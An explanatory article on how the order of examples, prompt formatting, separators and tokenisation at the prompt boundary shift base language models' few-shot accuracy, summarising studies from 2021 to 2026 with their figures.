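# Why example order, formatting and label frequency change a base language model's few-shot answers

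## What does a base model do with a few-shot prompt?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Most tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of existing text, such as web pages, books and code. It can still judge film reviews or translate sentences if the text it has to continue, called a few-shot prompt, opens with a few solved examples. Its accuracy can change by tens of percentage points when someone reorders the examples, changes the punctuation around them or lets one answer appear more often than another.

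### Predicting the next token

GPT-3 is a base model that OpenAI described in 2020. For the words "John took his hat and", it gave "left" a probability of 31%, "went" 19%, "coat" 13% and "put" 12%, according to *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023). Its full output is a list of probabilities for about 50,000 tokens. To produce running text, a separate routine picks one token from the list, adds it to the prompt and feeds the longer text back in. The routine can take the most likely token every time or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. These probabilities describe how human text continues, and *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) likens the list to a survey of all available human text on how the sentence goes on. The comparison is a little generous, since most long passages have never occurred before and the model has to generalise.

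Training adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to lower log loss. A token's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the sentence about John, the loss is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, if "left" came next, and −ln 0.12, or about 2.12, if "put" did. The loss is far higher for a token the model gave a probability near zero.

The average of this quantity over a large body of text is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that "yes" follows some phrase 70% of the time in the training text and "no" follows it 30% of the time. A model that gives "yes" 70% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives "yes" 90% also ranks "yes" first, but its average loss is 0.76 because its loss is high whenever "no" appears. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) treats log loss as a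 measure of coverage, because to score well a model must spread its probability over as much of the reference text as it can.

A base model calculates how likely a continuation is, regardless of whether it is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood but would fit the training text very badly. They prove that a well-fitted base model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

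### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Most people have only used instruction-tuned models, which are base models that developers have trained further to follow requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes an early method. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate responses to about 13,000 prompts, including good responses that contractors wrote. Contractors then ranked outputs from the model, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. They then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, to make the fine-tuned GPT-3 produce outputs with higher predicted rankings. Contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

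The same team's samples show the difference more clearly than the scores do. Given a short program and a question about the purpose of one variable, GPT-3 continued with four lettered options, as on an exam paper. Given a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more story requests. The team chose these prompts to show the contrast, and GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time. Fortune (2022) described the same behaviour with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. These are all plausible continuations of text, since questions followed by four options and lists of writing exercises are both common in print.

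Prompting a base model also differs in practice from prompting an instruction-tuned one. To build *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), two collections of machine-written English and Czech, researchers gave base models only the opening of a text. They had to ask instruction-tuned models to continue the text, and some of those models refused.

The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models has blurred since GPT-3, whose training mix was 60% filtered web crawl, with the rest from selected web pages, books and Wikipedia. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then on 100 billion more in a "midtraining" stage, to which the team deliberately added instruction data and worked reasoning. For people who want the older kind of base model, Arcee AI has released TrueBase, a checkpoint saved before the model was trained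 on any instruction data. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, grant that the distinction is fuzzy but think the data still differs in one way, because people who assemble instruction data select for right answers, while ordinary training text does not exclude wrong ones.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their further-trained versions and found that the training mostly changed how a judgement passes from a model's internal states into its answer. It made the models worse, on average, at distinguishing human-written from machine-written German in their answers, and better at judging negated statements.

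### The parts of a few-shot prompt

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, use this prompt to have GPT-3 judge film reviews:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are the examples, each an input with its label. "Amazing." is the test input, which still needs a label. The format is everything that stays the same from line to line: the words "Input" and "Sentiment", the colons, the spaces, the capitals and the line breaks. "Positive" and "Negative" are the label names, which stand for the two classes. The prompt also puts the examples in a particular order. Two examples can be ordered in two ways, four in 24 and eight in 40,320.

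An experimenter can vary any of this and still describe the task in the same words. Zhao and colleagues wrote fifteen formats for the film-review task. One presents the review as a tweet, another gives the answer as a number of stars, and a third imitates the "Critical reception" section of an encyclopedia article. When the examples change the model's predictions, researchers call it in-context learning, a term that *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) applied to GPT-3. The model's weights stay the same, and only the text before the test input changes. The paper left open whether the model learns a task afresh from the examples or recognises one from its training.

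After the final "Sentiment:", the model returns its usual list of probabilities. In an invented example, "Positive" gets 30%, "Negative" gets 20%, and everything else, including "Great" and "Mixed", gets the remaining 50%. The experimenter ignores everything except the two label names, rescales their probabilities to 60% and 40%, and records the answer "Positive". For longer answer options, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole completions, usually adjusting for length.

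For tasks such as extracting an airline's name from a sentence, Zhao and colleagues let the model write freely. They took the most probable token at each step until the model produced a line break, then checked whether the result matched the right answer exactly. A free continuation can drift off topic or give a synonym, whereas comparing the probabilities of two label names always returns one of them, even if the model gave each only a tenth of a percent. The comparison is also affected by anything that makes one label name more probable relative to the other, whether or not it has to do with the film.

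Chan and colleagues give an example of what such scoring can miss. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model could therefore continue a multiple-choice question with "C", followed by a sentence on why C is wrong. A scoring program that reads only the first letter would record C as the model's answer.

### A prompt without a command

The film-review prompt contains no request, and "sentiment classification" is the experimenter's description of what the model is doing. Some prompts open with an instruction such as "Classify the questions", but to a base model that line is more text, and the output is still an estimate of what follows. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that someone who types a question about the first person on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next.

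The sentence about John and his hat shows how a continuation can depend on the kind of document the prompt seems to come from. When the routine took the most probable token each time, GPT-3 added "left", started a new line and wrote a second sentence about John leaving with his hat, as though the first had come from a list of practice sentences. A novel would have continued differently, but the prompt was so short that it gave little evidence of which kind of text it came from.

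Examples help a base model identify what kind of text it is continuing. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a collection of passages with the last word missing. The passage alone does not show that exactly one word is missing, so a model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence rather than end it. When the team recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones in front, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With only one solved exercise, it fell to 72.5%, and the team guessed that the model needed several to recognise the pattern. A handful of exercises can hardly have improved GPT-3's English, so they probably helped by showing what kind of text it was in.

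### Two readings

There are two ways to understand a base model that changes its answer when someone moves a colon. The first is that the model is trying to label the review correctly but is clumsy at it. This reading assumes the model has a goal, and whether the sensitivities are evidence against such a goal is a separate question. Benchmarks usually rely on this reading when they treat the share of right answers as a measure of ability. The second is that the model is continuing a document whose type it must guess, and it produces a correct label when documents of that type usually continue with one.

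Chan and colleagues argue against assuming the first reading. They gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and 7,600 matching prompts in which the second sentence was "Sam made dinner." The first version implies that Sam made dinner, but the second implies nothing about whether Ann had lunch. Most of the models completed both sets by repeating whichever half of the opening sentence had not yet been repeated. On this account, the models produced the valid conclusions by following a pattern in the wording.

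Those prompts contained no solved examples. Adding some might make correct answers more likely, because if a document's answers have been right so far, the next one probably will be too. Chan and colleagues accept that examples could in principle steer a base model towards correct answers, but they doubt that this works reliably, because the model may copy only the examples' layout or label frequencies.

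Making the second reading precise requires Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief in light of evidence. The new odds of one hypothesis against another equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under the first than under the second. For example, a railway line has a signal fault on 10 days in 100, and the platform is crowded on 80% of fault days and 20% of ordinary days. Out of 100 days, 8 are crowded with a fault and 18 are crowded without one, so when a passenger finds a crowd, the chance of a fault is 8 in 26, or 31%. A crowd is four times as probable on a fault day as on an ordinary day, so the odds of a fault rise from 1:9 to 4:9.

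The passenger may care less about the fault than about whether the train will be late. If trains run late on 90% of fault days and 10% of ordinary ones, whether or not the platform is crowded, the chance of a late train was 18% before the passenger saw the platform. It is now 0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.1, or about 35%. A forecast that averages over the possible explanations, weighted by their revised probabilities, is called a posterior predictive. For a language model, the kind of day corresponds to the document type, the crowd to the prompt, and the late train to the next token. This is the core of one theory of in-context learning. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists it alongside rival theories that liken in-context learning to regression or to gradient descent.

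Suppose someone replaces the colons in the film-review prompt with dashes. The reviews are unchanged, so on the first reading any changed answer is a slip. Slips should fall mainly on the hard reviews and become rarer as models improve. On the second reading, an answer can change for good reason, because punctuation is evidence of the document type. Some layouts are typical of data files and others of magazine columns, and the share of favourable reviews may differ between them. But once several examples have made the document type plain, a dash should hardly matter to a model that predicts well. A swing of tens of points after such a change would therefore be hard to explain on either reading.

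Example order should be irrelevant if the model is simply labelling each input, although a poor labeller might be influenced by the last example. If the model is inferring what type of document the prompt comes from, the effect of order depends on the candidate documents. When the items in a list are unrelated, each example multiplies the odds between document types by its own factor, and the product is the same in any order, so the answer should not change. Some documents, however, put all the praise first and all the complaints after it. If the model assigns some probability to documents like these, two negative reviews at the end of the prompt are a reason to expect a third.

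## How much does accuracy change when only the order of the examples changes?

To measure the effect of order, researchers rearrange the examples and keep the examples themselves, their labels, the format and the test inputs the same. If they choose each answer by comparing the probabilities of the label names, the same prompt always gives the same answer, so any difference in accuracy between two runs comes from the order. In GPT-2 and GPT-3, that difference was sometimes as large as the gap between guessing and a nearly perfect score. In newer base models, tested on other tasks, it is more often a few percentage points.

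### Experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of example order on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, about half of them positive and half negative. They drew ten random sets of four examples and measured the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights on all 24 possible orders of each set. Changing the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than chance, to 93.4%, close to that of the best systems of the time. Order mattered about as much as the choice of examples, and sometimes more.

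Order can change accuracy even with only two examples. In one of the team's prompts, a negative review of a Disney sequel came before a positive review of a quiet independent film, and accuracy was 88.5%. Swapping the two reviews reduced accuracy to 51.3%. The swap changed both the last label and the last review, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. Four examples allow a finer comparison, because two positive and two negative reviews can form six label patterns, such as positive, positive, negative, negative, and each pattern has four versions that differ only in which review goes where.

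In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) extended the experiment to eleven tasks and to models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights. For each task, they used 256 test inputs and five sets of examples, each in 24 orders. The largest model was expensive to run, so they used only two sets for it, each in 12 orders. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two of the tasks, with the standard deviation (how far results typically lie from their average) in brackets. The second task is to say whether a sentence is subjective or objective.

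| Model | Film reviews (SST-2) | Subjective or objective (Subj) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 58.9 (7.8) | 52.1 (0.7) |
| GPT-2 0.3B | 61.0 (13.2) | 54.4 (7.9) |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 74.5 (10.3) | 56.4 (9.1) |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8 (10.8) | 59.7 (10.4) |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0 (10.7) | 49.1 (2.9) |
| GPT-3 175B | 93.9 (0.6) | 71.2 (7.3) |

These deviations reflect different sets of examples as well as different orders, so they don't completely isolate the effect of order. Still, the largest model's accuracy hardly varied on film reviews and varied a lot on the other task, where its four best orders averaged 81.1%, ten points above its overall average. The 2.7-billion-weight model varied less on that task, but only because it was at chance in almost every order, so a low standard deviation is a good sign only when the average is high.

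Adding examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of the GPT-2 models, but accuracy still varied a lot with order, and sometimes varied more. For comparison, models fine-tuned on a task from different random starting points typically differ by less than one point. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested much longer prompts. They found that order mattered little in classification with many examples, but on reasoning problems it mattered more as they added more worked solutions to the prompt. Their models were instruction-tuned or built for reasoning.

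With most of the failing prompts in Lu and colleagues' experiments, the model gave nearly every test input the same label. On a balanced test, a model that always answers "positive" scores 50%. A model that scores 51% may therefore still be able to tell good reviews from bad ones, but lean so strongly towards one label that its answers don't show it. A pull towards the most recent label (recency bias) could cause this. The team's remedy was to choose orders that gave more varied predictions.

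### How much of the range could be chance?

Any accuracy score depends partly on which questions are in the test. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has N questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/N). At 50% accuracy, that is 3.1 points for 256 questions and 2.2 points for 500. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Running the same questions again can reveal prediction noise but not data noise.

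A permutation experiment tests every order on the same questions, so an unusually hard test lowers all the scores together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing results question by question for this reason. Any difference between two orders' scores comes from the questions that the model gets right with one order and wrong with the other. Suppose a test of 500 questions has 100 of these, and each is equally likely to favour either order. The two scores will then typically differ by about 10 questions, or two percentage points, even though neither order is better.

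Comparing only the best and worst of many orders exaggerates chance differences. If 24 orders were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of three points, the best would beat the worst by about 12 points on average. A gap of eight points between the best and worst of 24 orders, on 256 questions, would therefore be weak evidence that order matters. Zhao and colleagues' gap of 39 points is far too large to explain this way.

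The measured variation also depends on how many orders a team tries. A team can try every order of four examples, but trying every order of eight is rarely practical. Ten random orders show the typical variation fairly well but the worst case poorly, since there is a 60% chance that they include none of the worst 5% of orders. The standard deviation is safer for comparing studies, because the gap between the best and worst orders tends to grow as a team tries more of them.

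### Good orders do not carry over between models

Lu and colleagues found that an order that helps one model may not help another, so the good orders aren't simply clearer than the rest. One order of four film reviews gave 88.7% accuracy in the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and 51.6% in the one with 0.8 billion. They also ranked all 24 orders by accuracy in each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion weights was 0.05. Rankings of the six label patterns looked unrelated across models too. No rule such as "end on a positive review" worked across models.

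The 37-point drop is much too big to be chance, but the correlation of 0.05 is weaker evidence than it looks. In the main experiment, the largest model's accuracy on film reviews had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, or one or two reviews out of 256. If its scores were that close together here, its ranking of the orders was probably mostly chance and wouldn't match any other ranking. Even with clear rankings, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.2 for 24 orders and about 0.45 for six label patterns. The GPT-2 models are a better test because their accuracy varied much more, and the team found that their rankings also seemed random.

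So a good order seems to be specific to one set of weights. This fits poorly with the idea that all these models infer the same document type from the same prompt. It also means that someone who finds a good order for one model has to search again for the next.

### Order compared with the choice of examples

Changing the examples usually changes their order too. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of order and selection. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples, applied the same ten shuffles to each set, and scored each of the 100 resulting prompts on 500 test questions. Before shuffling, they sorted each set by label and then alphabetically, or only alphabetically if there were no labels, so that the same shuffle could be compared across sets. Comparing the ten orders of one set shows the effect of order, and comparing the ten sets under one shuffle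 shows the effect of selection.

The tasks included sorting news stories and encyclopedia entries into categories, answering multiple-choice questions and solving mathematics problems. Averaged over all models and tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 points across orders and 2.25 points across sets of examples. The effect of changing the examples was only 9% larger than the effect of reordering them in classification, but 46% larger in mathematics.

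The study tested both base and instruction-tuned models. The next table shows its results for seven base models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Google's Gemma family, as standard deviations in percentage points.

| Base model | Across orders | Across sets of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.34 | 1.46 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.29 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 |
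| Gemma 2B | 2.17 | 2.79 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.61 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.04 | 2.09 |

These numbers are far below the ten points or so that most of the 2021 models showed on film reviews. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, because Li and colleagues didn't test film reviews. The two studies share a news task, AG News, and an encyclopedia task, DBPedia. On these, Gemma 2B had standard deviations across orders of 5.3 and 1.9 points, compared with 4.8 and 1.8 for the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 in Lu and colleagues' results. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differed and the GPT-3 figures include some effect of selection, but it gives no sign that Gemma 2B was steadier than the older model of similar size. Gemma 7B was steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point on the news task.

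Chance also makes the effects of order and selection look more alike than they are, because random scatter adds to both columns of the table. In the earlier example, where two orders differed on 100 of 500 questions for no systematic reason, each score carries about 1.4 points of scatter. If scatter were 1.4 points throughout the table, the real effects behind the overall averages of 1.97 for order and 2.25 for selection would be about 1.4 and 1.75, and selection would matter about 28% more than order instead of 14%. The true amount of scatter may be smaller or larger. A standard deviation of 1.2 points, like Qwen2.5 7B's, could be mostly scatter.

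A second experiment in the same study shows that the order effects are not all chance. The team tried 128 orders, picked the one with the highest accuracy on 1,000 development questions, and then scored it on 500 separate test questions. Across the seven base models and three of the classification tasks, the chosen orders beat the average by about three points on the test questions. If they had only been lucky on the development questions, they should have fallen back to the average. The biggest gain was for Qwen2.5 0.5B on news topics, from 26.3% to 36.5%. The chosen order did worse than average in only one of the 21 cases, Gemma 7B on encyclopedia entries.

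Li and colleagues also tried the best order for one set of mathematics problems, GSM8K, on another, MATH, and the best order for MATH on GSM8K. Neither did better than an average order. This is a much weaker test of transfer than the one in 2021, which gave different models the same examples in the same sequence. Here an order is a way of shuffling an alphabetical list. Putting the fifth problem first, for example, moves unrelated problems to the front in the two sets, so there was little reason to expect an order that worked for one to work for the other.

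### When order matters less

*On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) found that order matters less than these comparisons suggest. It argues that experiments on a single set of examples can mislead, because order may matter a great deal for that set and very little for most others. Pecher and colleagues tested mostly instruction-tuned models. For Flan-T5 on film reviews, shuffling one fixed set of examples gave a standard deviation of 3.0 points in F1, a score similar to accuracy. When they repeated the shuffling with many other choices of examples and data and averaged the results, the standard deviation was 0.9 points.

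They concluded that these models are not consistently sensitive to order. But their standard is strict, since a factor counts as important only if it produces more variation than all the other factors combined. Order usually failed this test on tasks with two classes and passed it more often on tasks with many. A factor can still matter if it fails, as with Zephyr-7B on film reviews, where order contributed 0.46 points and the choice of examples 0.74, fairly close to what Li and colleagues found.

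The quality of the examples may explain some of the disagreement. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) describes work that attributes order sensitivity to random selection, which can include examples that are poor or unlike the test input. Lu and colleagues mention an experiment in which order made little or no difference once researchers picked examples that resembled each test input. Lu and colleagues chose their own examples at random, so the large swings reported in 2021 are probably more typical of randomly chosen examples than of carefully chosen ones.

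### Measurements from 2026

Searching for a good order still improves accuracy, at least in instruction-tuned models. *PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) used a method that repeatedly samples orders and shifts towards those that score well. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and between 4 and 32 examples, it raised average accuracy over five classification tasks by 2.4 to 3.2 points. The gains were uneven. With four examples, accuracy on one film-review task rose only from 90.2% to 90.7%. With 32 examples, accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences rose from 79.2% to 86.8%. The largest GPT-3's accuracy had also varied widely on this second task.

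Gao and Gao (2026) report the most detailed recent measurement for base models in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base prompts with twelve labelled sentences, using labels such as "foo" and "bar" so that the model could not rely on the labels' meanings. Instead of accuracy, they measured a margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. An increase of one unit, called a nat, multiplies the odds of the correct label over the other by about 2.7.

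Reordering the twelve examples left the average margin unchanged, but it moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. The average margin on prompts of this kind was only 0.68 nats, so a shift of that size can easily turn a right answer into a wrong one. Gao and Gao trace the shifts to parts of the network that favour late examples, and find that other parts mostly counteract them.

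Gao and Gao's average stayed the same, while Zhao and colleagues found swings of 39 points in 2021, because the two experiments averaged over different things. Gao and Gao drew new examples for each prompt, so an order that favoured the correct label in one prompt could favour the wrong label in another, and the shifts cancelled out. Zhao and colleagues used the same examples in the same order for every test review. If that order biased the model towards "negative", it did so for all the reviews, and most of the positive ones could be labelled wrongly.

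## How much does accuracy change when only the formatting changes?

Changing only the format of a few-shot prompt, such as its punctuation, spacing or capitals, can change accuracy even when the examples and their order stay the same. In tests from 2023, mostly on base models, the best of ten formats with the same meaning typically beat the worst by 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gap was 76 points. These gaps come partly from how models split text into tokens and partly from how researchers score the answers.

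### Which formats count as equivalent

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar that generates prompt formats with the same meaning. Its basic unit is a field, such as "Passage: <text>", which has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for the text. The grammar also varies the spacing between fields, such as a line break or two vertical bars, and the capitalisation of the descriptors. For lists of answer options, it varies the numbering style (1, A, a or Roman numerals) and the punctuation around each number (brackets or a full stop).

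Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, ignoring capitalization. "Passage" can become "PASSAGE" but not "Text", since even a synonym might change the meaning slightly. A few other rules exclude prompts that nobody would write. For example, "Input:" can't be followed by a line break if the next field starts on the same line as the end of the input. If two separators match in the original format, they have to change together. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction at the top of the prompt changes too.

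These two formats are equivalent:

```
passage:<text>
answer:<label>
```

```
passage <text>
answer <label>
```

The task is to classify passages by the kind of stereotype they concern: gender, profession, race or religion. When the team took the most probable label as the answer, accuracy was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the colons must have done more than reduce the model to guessing. The model must have ranked a wrong label above the right one for nearly every passage, as would happen if it gave almost all of them the rarest label.

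### Searching for the best and worst formats

Sclar and colleagues define performance spread as the highest accuracy minus the lowest over a set of equivalent formats. Measuring it exactly for a single task with 320 formats and 2,500 test inputs would require a model to answer 800,000 prompts. Their program, FormatSpread, estimates the spread from a fraction of those prompts by treating the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which slot machines to play without knowing their payout rates. Each format is a machine, and each correct answer is a win.

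FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each format's true accuracy. Each distribution starts out centred on the accuracy of the task's original format. If that was 60%, each starts as Beta(7.5, 5), which has a mean of 7.5/12.5 and counts for about as much as 12 or 13 test results. In each round, the program draws one random number from every format's distribution, picks the format with the highest draw, and tests it on a small batch of new inputs. If the model gets 14 out of 20 right, the program adds 14 to the first number in that format's distribution and 6 to the second, giving Beta(21.5, 11), with a mean of 66%.

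Formats that do badly soon stop producing the highest draw, so most of the testing goes to the promising ones. After half the budget, the program keeps all its results but starts picking the lowest draw to find the worst format. With 40,000 prompts instead of 800,000, its estimate was within two points of the true spread. In a separate comparison with a budget of 51,200, its estimate was within one point, while dividing the budget equally among the formats gave an estimate within four.

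### Results from 2023

The team chose 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. Each prompt contained an instruction and either one or five examples, and the team kept the examples and their order fixed for each task. The models included three base models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family, the base model Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version.

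With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the 76-point gap came from LLaMA-2-13B. Some of that median spread is probably due to chance. If a fifth of the 1,000 test inputs switched randomly between right and wrong from one format to another, the best of ten formats would beat the worst by about three points, which is too little to explain gaps of 15 or 76 points.

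Ten formats also understate the full range. When the team tried 320 formats on LLaMA-2-70B with one example, the median spread was 17.1 points and the largest was 87.6. Trying 320 formats instead of ten should nearly double the spread if accuracies follow a bell curve, so these figures don't mean that the larger model was more sensitive. The standard deviation over 500 formats was about four points on the median task. That is roughly twice the standard deviation for newer base models when researchers changed the order of the examples, although the tasks and models were different.

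These results don't support any simple advice about punctuation. In two of the team's other comparisons, adding only a space after a double colon raised accuracy by 56 points on one task and lowered it by 20 on the other. Changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy on a third task from 61.4% to 71.4%, but no style of capitals was reliably better across formats. The separator and the numbering style had clearer individual effects. On 22% of tasks, at least two separators gave ranges of accuracy that did not overlap.

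Small improvements did not reliably lead to further ones, either. The team made two successive changes to a format and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, which is what randomly shuffling the scores would give. Each score came from only 250 test inputs, so noise may have hidden small trends. Still, someone who adjusts a prompt one character at a time and keeps whatever helps can't expect to arrive at the best format.

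Formats that suit one model often don't suit another. When one format beat another in LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so in LLaMA-2-13B 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the figure was 61%. Many of these pairs must have been nearly tied, which pulls both figures towards 50%. Even so, the results resemble the earlier finding that good example orders do not carry over between models.

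Changing the format can reverse which of two models scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the losing model would win by at least two points in a different format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A benchmark that uses one format for every model can therefore be unfair, because the format may favour one of them. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of accuracies over several formats.

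### Changing the character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character separating the examples. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma, the hash sign and the question mark. All of their models were instruction-tuned, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models. The table gives the performance spread in percentage points on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

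| Instruction-tuned model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

The team could put any of the models they ranked on MMLU in first place by choosing the character between the examples. But the spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, and sometimes a single character causes most of it. Gemma-2-9B scored 65.0% on CommonsenseQA with a question mark between the examples and between 79.0% and 81.4% with each of the other 29 characters. The team also tested GPT-4o on MMLU, where it had the largest spread, 45.6 points, but it scored at least 61% with 28 of the 30 characters. Its lowest score, 33.0%, also came with the question mark.

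A question mark used to separate examples can make the answer before it look like a guess, as in "B?". Many of the other separators leave it unclear where one example ends and the next begins. Adding a line to the prompt that named the separator usually raised average accuracy. For Llama-3.1-70B on CommonsenseQA, it rose from 52.2% to 77.8%. At least some of the errors therefore seem to come from uncertainty about the prompt's layout.

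### Why a space at the end of a prompt matters

Before a model can process a prompt, a program called a tokeniser divides the text into tokens. Most tokenisers attach a space to the word after it, so "Sentiment: Positive" in the film-review prompt would normally become "Sentiment", ":" and " Positive". If the prompt ends with "Sentiment:", the model can continue with " Positive". If the prompt has a space after the colon, that space becomes a token of its own, and the next token has to be "Positive" without a space. The text is the same, but that sequence of tokens is rare in the training data.

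*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) calls this the prompt boundary problem. The end of the prompt always forces a token break, even where the tokeniser would not have put one if it had seen the whole text. *SuperBPE* (2025) illustrates the problem with a model trained on equal numbers of the strings AA, AB and BB, where the tokeniser treats AB as a single token. Half of the strings that begin with A continue with B, but a model given the prompt "A" will assign B almost no probability, because the separate token A is only followed by another A in training.

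In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that leading models gave the correct continuation about a thousand times less probability when a prompt ended partway through a token. English prompts mostly avoid this problem as long as they don't end in a space, because the continuation usually starts with one. Chinese has no spaces between words, and up to a quarter of its word boundaries fall inside a token, according to the same paper.

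In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a tokenised model with one that reads raw bytes, to see how much of the lost accuracy comes from the tokeniser. In Python code, each byte is usually a single character. Both were base models with 7 billion weights and the same architecture, trained on Python code. The team tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, adding various kinds of blank space to the end of each prompt. The table shows the percentage of problems solved for most of these variants.

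| Added to the end of the prompt | Tokenised model | Byte-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.1 | 27.4 |
| Space and line break | 0.6 | 26.8 |
| Line break | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| Line break and three spaces | 33.5 | 27.4 |
| Line break and four spaces | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| Line break and tab | 34.1 | 25.6 |
| Two line breaks | 0.0 | 28.0 |

None of these additions changes what the program should do. The collapse must come mainly from the tokens, because the byte-level model was given the same line breaks and carried on as before. If the main cause were that two line breaks suggest the function has ended, the byte-level model should have moved on to something else too. The smaller losses fit this explanation. Python programmers usually indent by four spaces, and tokenisers tend to attach the last one to the next word, which may be why adding three spaces did almost no harm and adding four lowered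 the tokenised model's score by 8.5 points.

The byte-level model solved fewer problems when nothing was added, but a model can read bytes without losing accuracy. A third model, trained mostly on tokens and partly on bytes, solved between 31% and 34% of the problems, depending on the ending, when it read the prompt as bytes.

The effect is smaller when researchers score multiple-choice questions by ranking the probabilities of the answer letters. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared prompts ending in "Answer:" with and without a trailing space on 15 base and instruction-tuned models. Omitting the space from the prompt and making it part of the answer token raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.5 points on MMLU, and by as much as 11.7 points on another test. This changed which model came first on MMLU. For the base model Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was 2.5 points without examples and 1.9 with five, so seeing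 the unusual tokens in the examples narrowed the gap only slightly.

That study also included a control in which the team numbered the options 1 to 4 instead of using letters. The two versions of the prompt then gave identical results for Llama 3.1 8B, because its tokeniser always separates a space from a digit and so produced the same tokens for both.

The "A" at the start of a line in the list of options can be a different token from the " A" after "Answer:". *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, therefore puts a space before every option. This didn't help Llama 3.1 8B in *Mind the Gap*, where accuracy was 63.3% with the extra spaces and 63.9% without them.

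Tokenisation may also have affected the experiment on characters between examples. Su and colleagues' published settings omit the usual space between "Answer:" and the letter. Their instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored at most 52.0% on MMLU, while the same model scored 67% to 69% in *Mind the Gap* without any examples. The prompts also differed in other ways, but a prompt that already lowers a model's accuracy may exaggerate the effect of one more unusual character.

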